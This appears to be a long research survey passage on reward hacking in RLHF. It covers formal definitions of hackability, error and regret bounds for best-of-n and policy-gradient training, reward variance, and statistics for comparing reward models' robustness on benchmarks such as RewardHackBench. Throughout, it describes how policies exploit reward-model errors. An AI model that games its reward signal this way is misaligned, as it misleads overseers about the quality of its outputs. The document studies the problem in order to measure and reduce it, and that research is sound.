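Mathematical results suggest that no score for the reward model alone, even from a larger or harder benchmark, can reliably predict which of several good reward models will train the best policy. The harm from a reward model's errors also depends on which answers the policy gives and how the optimizer uses the reward model's scores. Some of these results are worst-case, meaning they prove that a bad combination of reward model and policy exists but not how often it occurs in training.

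### A definition that almost every reward model fails

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, has

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is a policy's average reward. The definition doesn't mention an optimizer. It is enough that two such policies exist.

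Even a reward model with perfect accuracy can be hackable. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reward model scores them 1, 0.6 and 0, so it ranks every pair correctly. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true quality of 0.5. A policy that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time averages 0.55 on both. The first policy therefore has a higher proxy reward despite its lower true quality.

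The main theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a set of policies that includes every slight variation of at least one policy. If neither the proxy reward nor the true reward is constant on that set, the two are unhackable only if they rank all its policies identically. For answers to a single prompt, this means the proxy scores must equal the true qualities up to a shift and a positive scale factor. Considering only policies with nearly the highest possible proxy reward doesn't remove this requirement, because that smaller set also includes every slight variation of at least one policy.

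Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition missing from the original theorem.) For example, suppose a robot can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. Rewarding it for only two of the rooms is unhackable, but rewarding it for only one isn't. However, training changes a language model's probabilities gradually, so the theorem about slight variations is more relevant.

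Almost every trained reward model is therefore hackable, so the definition is useless for ranking them. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee that optimization will do harm. If hackability required the two rewards to rank some pair of policies in opposite order by more than 0.05 each, the example with three answers would not count as hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a similar threshold for models of an environment's behavior, and applying one to reward models would give a graded measure.

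*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of hackability that depends on the starting policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, but the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the starting policy. The earlier toy example with one rare, overrated answer meets this definition. Its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability under the starting policy, but maximizing them lowers acceptability from 0.743 to 0.4.

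### Small average errors and large losses

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can fit its training data closely and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning one whose true quality falls far short of the best policy's. This can happen because training error is averaged over the answers in the data, and optimization changes how often the policy gives each answer.

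Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how large the loss can be for best-of-n. They assume a single prompt, rewards within a fixed range, and a known mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, over the starting policy's own answers. For any other policy $\pi$, the average error is then at most

$$\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

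$C$ is large when $\pi$ often gives answers that the starting policy $\pi_0$ rarely gives. Suppose the reward model overrates answers with the flaw, which appears in 1 of 200 answers, by 1 and makes no other errors. Its mean squared error is only 0.005. For a policy that gives only flawed answers, $C$ is 200 and the bound is 1, which equals the reward model's average error on that policy's answers.

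Drawing n samples can make an answer at most n times as likely, so the bound for best-of-n becomes $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$. In the same example, this is 0.14 at n = 4 and 0.57 at n = 64, while the actual average errors are 0.02 and 0.27. But Huang and colleagues proved that for every n and every $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4, there is a case in which the regret of best-of-n is about as large as the bound, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case result, and the same average error could also be spread harmlessly over many answers.

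The loss also depends on the optimizer. Huang and colleagues designed an alternative to best-of-n that multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor that grows linearly with its score. In the best policy under a KL penalty, this factor grows exponentially. In the example with the flaw, the linear method would give flawed answers 5.5% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 99% for the KL-penalized policy, although $\beta$ means something slightly different in each method. On school mathematics problems with an OpenAssistant reward model, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, but it didn't fall under the alternative method with the same reward model and starting policies.

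A guarantee that holds for all policies and optimizers would need a limit on the reward model's largest error instead of its average error. If no score for any possible answer were off by more than $\delta$, a change that raised the proxy reward could lower true quality by at most $2\delta$. Resistance to exploitation would then depend only on the reward model. But nobody can check every possible text, and the scrambled texts that outscored GPT-5's answers show that even a leading reward model makes very large errors.

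### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also fail by giving the policy too little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's answers to a prompt. Consider a simplified policy with a separate parameter $\theta_y$ for each answer $y$. Without a KL penalty, training changes the parameter at the rate

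$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average score. If all the likely answers score about the same, the difference $r(y) - V$ is close to zero for each of them and the policy hardly changes.

Razin and colleagues analyzed ordinary language models, assuming exact gradients and very small training steps. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of $-1/3$. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this lower bound ten times as long. The bound applies to every reward model, however accurate, and not only in the worst case.

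The limit applies to gains in proxy reward as well as true reward, so low variance also delays exploitation. In an experiment with a fixed number of training steps, a reward model whose scores vary little could look robust only because the policy had barely changed.

A second theorem, a worst-case result that assumes the simplified policy, shows that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves true quality arbitrarily slowly, and another that improves it quickly despite ranking almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model works because it scores a single good answer far above everything else. But best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so with that method no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one.

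To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B policy with six reward models, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. Five were ordinary reward models trained on different mixtures of answers. They made the sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance. The table shows how each property correlated with the gains after one pass through the prompts:

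| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in proxy reward | Correlation with gain in gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | -0.76 | -0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from an existing dataset | -0.93 | -0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. There are only six reward models, so the artificial one has a large influence, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which models are included. They also found that training on some proxies initially raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. But with longer training, the gold reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may fall.

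Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance, but it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. In preliminary experiments, this rescaling didn't change the pattern.

### Two reward models that swap places

Reward variance depends on the policy, and so does the harm done by a wrong ranking. A small example with three answers shows how much this can matter:

| | Good answer | Fair answer | Bad answer |
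| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True quality | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Score from reward model X | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Score from reward model Y | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| How often the weak policy gives it | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| How often the strong policy gives it | 49% | 49% | 2% |

Both reward models rank two of the three pairs correctly. X wrongly puts the bad answer above the fair one, and Y wrongly puts the fair answer above the good one. Selecting among the policies' answers gives these average true qualities:

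| Policy | No selection | Best-of-4, X | Best-of-4, Y | Best-of-64, X | Best-of-64, Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Strong | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

At n = 4, reward model X harms the weak policy and improves the strong one, while Y does the reverse, so neither is more exploitable in general. The update rule for the simplified policy gives the same pattern at the start of training.

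Measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers sometimes helps. When two of the weak policy's answers differ, X ranks them correctly only 8% of the time and Y 96%, which correctly predicts that Y does better at n = 4. But at n = 64, X does better because a good answer usually appears among the samples and X always picks it.

Razin and colleagues proved a more extreme version for training speed, again with the simplified policy. They considered two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a different excellent answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that almost never gives one of these answers learns arbitrarily slowly from the reward model that favors that answer, but quickly from the other.

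This theorem also describes a worst case, but the best reward model also differed between policies in a more typical setting. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The lowest-scoring reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, this did not lead to a larger rise in gold reward. Differences in variance might also explain part of the lineage effect in PPO.

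### Errors that are harmless or helpful

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) examine which errors matter in policy-gradient training, which includes PPO. Their theory covers a single prompt, a simple policy, exact gradients and no KL penalty. Under the update rule above, training directly reinforces an answer only if it scores above the policy's average, and does so more strongly if the answer is already likely.

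An incorrect score below the average is therefore usually harmless, unless it belongs to the best answer. An incorrect score for a very rare answer also has little effect, but only for a limited time. With typical values in the formula, training on the wrong score stays within 1% of training on the right one for one unit of time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate) if the answer's initial probability is below about one in a million. This threshold shrinks exponentially as training continues. The result therefore doesn't cover a flaw that appears in 1 of 200 answers.

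Some reward-model errors can speed up training. Suppose the best answer has a quality of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others -1, and the mediocre answer is much more common than the best one. With correct scores, the policy first learns to give the mediocre answer almost every time. It then improves extremely slowly, because the reward for an answer that makes up nearly all the output barely differs from the average reward. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer -1, the policy moves directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough.

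The same mechanism can make an error harmful even when the best answer still has the highest score. In the example with two policies, reward model X scores the bad answer above the weak policy's average, so training initially makes that policy more likely to give the bad answer.

Shang and colleagues observed a similar effect when they trained a 1.7B model to satisfy two constraints per prompt. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could teach the model only the easier one, whereas rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both.

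These results led them to propose harm-aware accuracy. It differs from ordinary accuracy in that an item also counts as correct if every wrong answer scores below the policy's average:

$$\max_k r(y_k^-) < \max\{r(y^+),\, \bar V\}.$$

Here $y^+$ is the right answer, the $y_k^-$ are the wrong ones, and $\bar V$ is the average score of a sample of the policy's answers. If the right answer scores 0.2, the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.3 and the policy's answers 0.5 on average, this counts as an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. The same reward model can therefore have different harm-aware accuracy with different policies.

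Shang and colleagues trained four policies of 1B to 3B parameters with each of 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in gold reward than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by harm-aware accuracy usually gave a result closer to that of the best choice. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

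The correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so even the highest of these would be weak evidence for a single policy. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on the prompts used for training. The experiment measured how much the policies improved, so high harm-aware accuracy doesn't show that a reward model would withstand longer optimization.

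### How preference data limits useful divergence

The amount of preference data also affects how far a policy can usefully move from its starting point. Aouad and colleagues model the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A share $p$ of these answers is relevant to any given prompt. Annotators compare $M$ pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompts the policy will later face, and the starting policy is no better than chance at picking good answers. If the trained policy stays within a KL divergence of $K$, its average gain in gold reward is at most

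$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term in the minimum arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The policy can't do better than pick the best of these, and the highest of $m$ normal draws is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean.

If $p$ is 0.01, 100,000 comparisons support a useful divergence of up to 7.6 nats and a gain of up to $3.9\sigma$. A million comparisons raise these limits to 9.9 nats and $4.5\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the divergence budget only logarithmically with the amount of data.

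Optimizing past this limit doesn't necessarily lower quality. In the case used to show that gains of this order are achievable, the proxy reward is the best possible estimate from the data and equals the gold reward on average, so further optimization would neither improve quality nor reduce it. Real reward models are less well calibrated, so optimizing further adds a risk of overoptimization.

In experiments, Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached. For a 0.6B proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward, slightly more than $\log M$ (99.0%) and much more than the square root of $M$ (80.3%) or $M$ itself (57.1%). When they added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the square root of $\log M$ still explained 95.1%. These fits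 describe the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they support the recommended budget only indirectly.

Because the rewards in the model are random, its limit describes the average case instead of the worst one. The model also treats the quality of each answer as independent of the quality of similar answers, but real reward models rely on generalizing between them. The formula has no term for a reward model's size or family. If it holds even roughly, a reward model trained on more preference data can support more optimization than another with the same architecture. If the preference pairs were equally informative, the 26 million that Skywork's developers curated for their newer models would support up to 5.8 nats more optimization than the 80,000 used for an older one.

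## When two reward models' robustness scores can be compared

Two reward models' robustness scores can differ even when neither model is more robust, because of the test items, the scale of the scores, unequal conditions or luck in training. Published comparisons seldom rule out luck. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

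### Sampling error in a single score

On RewardHackBench, the set of doctored answers from *HARVE*, GRM 3B scored the sound answer higher in 15 of the 70 pairs that test for missing caveats (21.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 32%). Skywork-V2 3B did so in 53 of the 70 (75.7%, with an interval of about 64% to 84%). The intervals are far apart, so these two models do differ on pairs of this kind. Most differences in the benchmark are much smaller. With 70 pairs, two scores near 75% have to differ by about 14 points to be significantly different in an ordinary test.

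Robustness scores can depend on which pairs are in the test set. *HARVE* used 20 other pairs with missing caveats to develop its repair method, and all eight reward models did worse on these than on the 70 test pairs. On average, the doctored answer won in 63% of the 20 pairs and 40% of the 70. For InternLM2 1.8B, the figures were 65% and 26%. The 20 pairs apparently happened to be harder.

The models ranked in almost the same order on both sets of pairs, with GRM 3B last and InternLM2 20B and Skywork-V2 3B ahead of the rest. A hard set lowers every model's score, so the scores change more than the differences between models do.

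Repeating an evaluation on the same items does not reveal the error that comes from the choice of items. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, ran one model three times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. The paper warns against treating this as a confidence interval, because the choice of items is the main source of uncertainty and the items were the same in every run.

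### Paired tests

The two highest averages on RewardHackBench are 84.1% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 8B and 82.8% for Skywork-V2 3B, or 813 and 801 of the 967 pairs. If each model had been tested on its own random sample of 967 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 points, which is larger than the 1.3-point difference between them.

Both models scored the same pairs, though, so a paired test is more appropriate. It ignores the pairs that both models got right or both got wrong, because these don't help to separate the models. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that only the first model got right and $c$ the number that only the second got right. McNemar's test calculates

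$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and a value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

The two averages reveal that $b - c = 12$, but not how large $b$ and $c$ are. The result depends heavily on this:

| Situation | $b$ | $c$ | $z$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 8B model gets everything right that the 3B model does, and 12 more pairs | 12 | 0 | 3.46 |
| The two models disagree as little as their scores on the 13 exploits allow | 52 | 40 | 1.25 |
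| The two models never make the same mistake | 166 | 154 | 0.67 |

The same averages would therefore be strong evidence of a difference in the first situation and hardly any evidence in the last. This is why a paired test normally needs the result for every item.

Here, the scores for each exploit happen to be enough to answer the question. For example, the 8B model got 15 more pairs right than the 3B model on answers to a similar but different question, and 16 fewer on legal padding. Adding up the gains and losses separately shows that $b$ is at least 52 and $c$ at least 40, so $z$ can't exceed 1.25, and the benchmark doesn't establish which of its two leaders is better. Even at this lowest possible rate of disagreement, a gap of 1.2 points would need about 2,400 pairs to reach significance, or about 6,900 with an unpaired test.

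### Choosing which pairs to count

Of the 967 test pairs, 548 are new professional pairs and 419 are general pairs that already appeared in RewardBench. These accuracies, recalculated from the scores on each exploit, separate the two groups:

| Reward model | 548 professional pairs | 419 general pairs | All 967 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 8B | 80.5 | 88.8 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 82.5 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
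| InternLM2 20B | 82.7 | 76.4 | 79.9 |
| GRM 3B | 66.1 | 85.0 | 74.2 |
| FsfairX 8B | 77.9 | 63.7 | 71.8 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 80.7 | 58.5 | 71.0 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 73.7 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| Skywork-V2 0.6B | 71.0 | 63.0 | 67.5 |

The overall leader ranks fourth on the professional pairs, behind InternLM2 20B, RM-Mistral 7B and Skywork-V2 3B. RM-Mistral is one pair ahead of the leader on these pairs, although it is 13 points behind overall.

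InternLM2 20B leads the 8B Skywork model by 12 of the 548 professional pairs. This lead is not statistically significant, since the scores on each exploit imply that $z$ is at most 1.63, so the new order at the top is no more certain than the old one. We can be more confident that the 8B model's overall lead over InternLM2 comes entirely from the general pairs, where it got 52 more right.

The weighting of the exploits also affects the comparison. If each of the 13 exploits counted equally, the three models with the highest overall averages would score 82.7%, 82.2% and 81.2%, instead of 84.1%, 82.8% and 79.9%. No weighting is correct for every purpose. A developer of a legal assistant should care mostly about the professional pairs, while someone building a general chatbot may reasonably give more weight to the others.

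### Tuning to public benchmarks

The shift may have occurred because the two groups test different skills, or because developers tuned their models, deliberately or not, on the general pairs, which were public long before RewardHackBench appeared.

Developers can tune to a benchmark without training on any of its prompts, by using its scores to choose between training runs. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a reward model, each with a true accuracy of 85%. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 88% on 419 pairs by luck. Real versions share many errors, which makes this advantage smaller. But developers also keep the training data that raised the score, and some of that improvement may be specific to the benchmark.

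Malik and colleagues found a possible sign of such tuning when they compared scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The two scores were less correlated for other developers' reward models than for their own, and they suggest that the other developers may have optimized for the older benchmark. That is plausible, but their own models also had more training code and data in common and may have covered a wider range of quality, both of which would tend to strengthen the correlation.

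The best-documented case of training on test prompts is the overlap between RewardBench and the first version of Skywork's set of 80,000 preference pairs. Skywork's set included prompts that Llama 3.1 405B had generated when researchers gave it an empty conversation to continue, and some of them matched prompts in RewardBench. natolambert thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of these prompts, so the model may have reproduced them from its training data. A developer could contaminate a training set this way without using the benchmark directly.

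This overlap probably doesn't explain the 8B Skywork model's lead on the general pairs. Only 36 of the 419 prompts matched, and *HARVE* tested the second version of the model, which came after Skywork removed matching prompts from the data. Even if the overlap had turned 36 wrong verdicts into right ones, it would account for only 8.6 points of the model's 12.4-point lead over InternLM2 20B.

Removing exact matches doesn't remove all overlap. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang points out that a search for shared word sequences misses paraphrased prompts and can miss multiple-choice questions with reordered options. Outsiders can't search the data for Skywork's V2 series because Skywork did not release it, so Wang, who worked on the competing HelpSteer2-Preference models, looked for indirect evidence of overlap.

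The test uses 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench, a benchmark of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Each question ends with an instruction to write the chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters, which should make no difference because each answer also gives its letter elsewhere. A reward model that had learned this particular format might do worse without it:

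| Skywork 8B reward model | Original accuracy | Without repeated letters | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V2, Llama 3.1, 40 million pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1, 26 million pairs | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First series, version 0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |
| First series, version 0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |

Before the change, the model trained on 40 million pairs led its sibling by nine questions out of 154. Afterwards it trailed by five, which is well within sampling error, so the reversal itself proves little. It is more suspicious that the model got 21 fewer questions right after the change, while its sibling got only seven fewer. But all five models lost some accuracy, so the repeated letters may have made the answers easier to judge. Wang considers it possible, but not certain, that the developers trained on benchmark data.

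Wang suggests that benchmarks should label reward models by how much their developers disclose, and that some benchmarks should keep their test data private. Private test data makes it much harder to tune a model to the benchmark, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the data's labels or running paired tests on the items.

### Score scales

Different reward models' scores have no common unit, so an exploit that raises one model's score by 1.5 and another's by 1.0 is not necessarily more effective against the first. Researchers therefore normalize score gains, and which model looks more robust can depend on the method they choose.

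Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* gives the score statistics of two real reward models on the same 985 preference pairs. One belongs to the Starling series and the other is an OpenAssistant model with 1.4B parameters. The last three rows apply the invented gains of 1.5 and 1.0 to them:

| | Starling | OpenAssistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score of preferred answers | 4.25 | 1.05 |
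| Average score of rejected answers | 1.60 | 0.22 |
| Average margin between the two | 2.64 | 0.82 |
| Standard deviation of all scores | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Gain from the exploit, raw | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Gain in average margins | 0.57 | 1.21 |

The exploit has a larger effect on the Starling model when measured in standard deviations, but about twice as large an effect on the OpenAssistant model when measured in average margins, the usual gap between a preferred and a rejected answer. On the OpenAssistant model, its effect is larger than that gap.

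The margin is probably more relevant to best-of-n, where an exploit matters if it makes a bad answer score higher than a good one. But dividing by the margin counts ordinary inaccuracy as exploitability. The OpenAssistant model's margin is small largely because the model ranks only 59% of the pairs correctly.

Training on preferences compares answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can add a different arbitrary constant to its scores for each prompt without changing any ranking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the lowest or median score of several reward models meaningless unless their constants agree. The constants also inflate the standard deviation across prompts. If a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 among answers to the same prompt, and the constants add a standard deviation of 3 between prompts, the overall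 standard deviation is $\sqrt{1^2+3^2} \approx 3.2$. An exploit that raises a score by one within-prompt standard deviation then raises it by only about 0.3 overall standard deviations.

Calculating the standard deviation separately for each prompt avoids this. Eisenstein and colleagues instead added a small penalty during training that keeps the sum of each pair's two scores close to zero.

Rescaling each reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1 preserves the order of results under that reward but hides how far apart they were. The best result always gets a 1, whether it was much better than the worst or hardly better at all. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) rescales several kinds of reward this way, separately for each level of compute. It therefore also reports the original reward and, where available, a common measure of accuracy. Only the common measure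 can show which reward led to better answers.

Avoiding score gains altogether is often simpler. Tamber and colleagues count an edit as successful if the wrong answer ends up above the right one, which requires no common unit. Malik and colleagues converted scores to ranks within each prompt when they tested whether reward models favor answers from their own base model. However, ranks omit the size of the score differences, which affects PPO.

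Accuracy has a common unit, but comparing drops in accuracy can still be misleading because guessing gets 50%. In Wang's test, the model trained on 40 million pairs fell by 13.6 points, which was 45% of its advantage over guessing. Version 0.1 of the first series fell by only 5.5 points, but that was 65% of its 8.5-point advantage. The model with the larger drop therefore looks more robust when the drop is measured as a share of the advantage over guessing.

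### Equal conditions

Robustness scores also need to be read alongside ordinary accuracy. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would be useless, but it would never fail the test in which Tamber and colleagues insert an unrelated sentence, because no sentence could raise its score. It would fail RewardHackBench, because *HARVE* counts a tie as a failure.

Some tests attack only the items that a reward model initially ranks correctly. If each model is tested on its own set of such items, an inaccurate model is tested only on the easiest ones and may look robust for that reason. Tamber and colleagues avoid this problem by using prompts that every tested model ranks correctly, but those prompts are therefore all fairly easy.

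Two reward models' attack success rates are comparable only if the attacks used the same search budget. For policies trained against the reward models, the closest equivalent is comparing them at the same KL divergence from the same starting policy, with the same training algorithm. Using the same KL penalty weight in both runs doesn't guarantee the same divergence if the reward models' scores differ in scale.

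Policies at the same KL can still differ in how fully they have been trained. Coste and colleagues recorded reward and KL at successive points of the same run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy partway through training may not yet have the best reward possible at that KL. They trained a separate policy for each penalty weight, each for a number of steps they considered roughly sufficient. This takes more compute, but makes it less likely that slow training will be mistaken for a robust reward model.

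The software that runs the test can also affect scores. Interconnects found that the Starling model's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 77.6% when the batch size (the number of texts processed at once) went from 1 to 20. That difference is almost as large as the gap between the two leaders on RewardHackBench. Before the developers adjusted the software, a similar change in batch size had moved another model's accuracy from about 43% to 48%, though that model was close to guessing and had the wrong conversation format.

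Padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long, is part of the cause. Many reward models produce their score at the end-of-text marker, and the software can cut off that marker or misidentify its position. Rounding errors also depend on the batch and, though small, can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher. Interconnects gives an expected error of 1% to 3% for most accuracy results.

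### Training the same reward model again

The discussion so far treats each reward model as fixed, which is enough for a developer choosing between two finished models. A claim that one training method, size or family is more robust than another needs more evidence, because repeating the same training procedure would produce a different reward model.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how different. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks. The table shows the average accuracy and standard deviation for the two larger sizes. The last column, calculated here on the assumption of normal distributions, is the chance that a single 770M run scores higher than a single 3B run:

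| Task | 770M | 3B | Chance of the wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 2% |
| Helpful answers | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 17% |
| Factual consistency | 88.3 ± 1.2 | 91.3 ± 0.5 | 1% |

One run of each size would usually give the right order, but for helpful answers it would be wrong about one time in six.

The 25 models are much less alike when someone optimizes against them. On the Reddit and helpfulness tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different best-of-16 answers more than half the time at every size. Some of these disagreements must be harmless, since several of the 16 answers may be about equally good. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen answers clearly lower than the model that chose them did. This gap remained at larger sizes, and reinforcement learning made the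 disagreement worse.

Reward models with almost identical accuracy still seem to have different errors that a policy can exploit. A single run from each of two recipes is therefore weak evidence about which recipe produces reward models that are harder to exploit.

Repeating only the fine-tuning captures just part of the variation between training runs. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed with each other more than models from different pretraining runs did, and they also overrated the answers the others chose. Few developers can afford to pretrain a base model several times, so most can only repeat the fine-tuning and say that the true variation is probably larger.

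Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. The arbitrary constants could account for some of that variation. Their simulation shows more directly why the errors of a single run matter. In each of 1,000 trials, they added random errors to the reward estimates for three possible answers whose true rewards were known. Optimizing against these estimates produced a policy worse than choosing at random in 39% of trials, compared with 0.15% when the optimization accounted for each estimate's uncertainty. Testing only one reward model could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about the training process that produced it.

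Variation between runs can be larger than sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed that controls the order of the data and the starting values of the added weights. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, sampling error was ±3.4 points and the variation between runs was about twice that. A paired test would reduce the sampling error in a comparison, but not the variation between runs. The model was not a reward model, however, and accuracy varied far less in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. It is less clear how much exploitability varies between runs, and measuring this for a given recipe requires repeated training.

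### What a comparison should report

- The number of items behind each score, a confidence interval and the result for every item, or at least the number of items that only one of the two models got right.
- Scores for each subset, with new items separate from items that were public before the reward models were trained, and any known overlap with the training data.
- Accuracy before the attack or rewording, on the same items for both models.
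- Success rates or ranks where possible. If the comparison uses score gains, it should give the raw gains, the normalization and the spread of scores within each prompt.
- The exact version of each reward model, the conversation format, the numerical precision and the batch size.
- The attack budget, fixed in advance, or the gold reward over a range of KL divergences with the same starting policy and algorithm.
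- The number of training runs for each recipe, and whether the seed changed in fine-tuning only or in pretraining as well.

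## When a difference can be put down to size or architecture

A reliable difference between two reward models isn't enough to identify its cause. Public 8B and 70B models usually differ in base model, preference data and release date as well as in size. Showing that size causes the difference requires comparing models that differ only in size. It also requires measuring exploitation directly, because a larger model could be more accurate without being harder to exploit.

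### Size and score on RewardHackBench

*HARVE* tested eight reward models with 0.6B to 20B parameters. The rank correlation between size and average score is about 0.63, which looks fairly strong, so size could help. However, the 20B model has a lower average than some smaller ones, which supports the paper's conclusion that scale alone does not solve the problem.

With only eight models, though, the correlation is very uncertain. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval gives

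$$\operatorname{artanh}(0.63) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{8-3}} \approx 0.74 \pm 0.88,$$

which converts back to correlations from about -0.14 to 0.92. The data therefore establish neither that size helps nor that it doesn't. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as independent, and three of the eight come from Skywork and two from InternLM2.

The correlation also changes with the choice of models and test items. These figures, calculated here from the published scores, show how much:

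| Reward models | Test | Rank correlation with size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All eight | All 967 pairs | 0.63 |
| All eight | 548 professional pairs | 0.64 |
| All eight | 419 general pairs | 0.24 |
| The six with at least 3B parameters | All 967 pairs | 0.09 |
| All eight | Hard comparisons in RM-Bench | -0.16 |

Almost all of the link between size and score on the full test comes from the two smallest models, which have the lowest averages. From 3B upward, size and score are nearly unrelated.

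If the true correlation is 0.63, a study would need about 18 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even with that many models, it could not separate the effect of size from the effects of other factors that vary with size. On RewardHackBench, the two 3B models differ from each other by 8.7 points, and the two 8B models by 12.3. InternLM2's reward model gains 9.9 points between 1.8B and 20B, so a difference of about 10 points can appear with or without a change in size.

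The InternLM2 comparison at least stays within one family. The 20B version does better than the 1.8B version on ten of the 13 exploits, worse on two and equally well on one. But in other tests, the 7B version did better than the 20B version, scoring higher on RMB and producing a better policy in the experiment by Frick and colleagues.

### Base model and data can matter more than size

The report on Skywork-Reward-V2 by Liu and colleagues includes several comparisons that change mainly one thing. The table shows their effect on the average RM-Bench score:

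| What changes | What stays the same | RM-Bench average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size, from 0.6B to 8B | Qwen3 family, data and settings | 74.4 to 82.6 |
| Base model, from Qwen3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | Size, data and settings | 82.6 to 92.8 |
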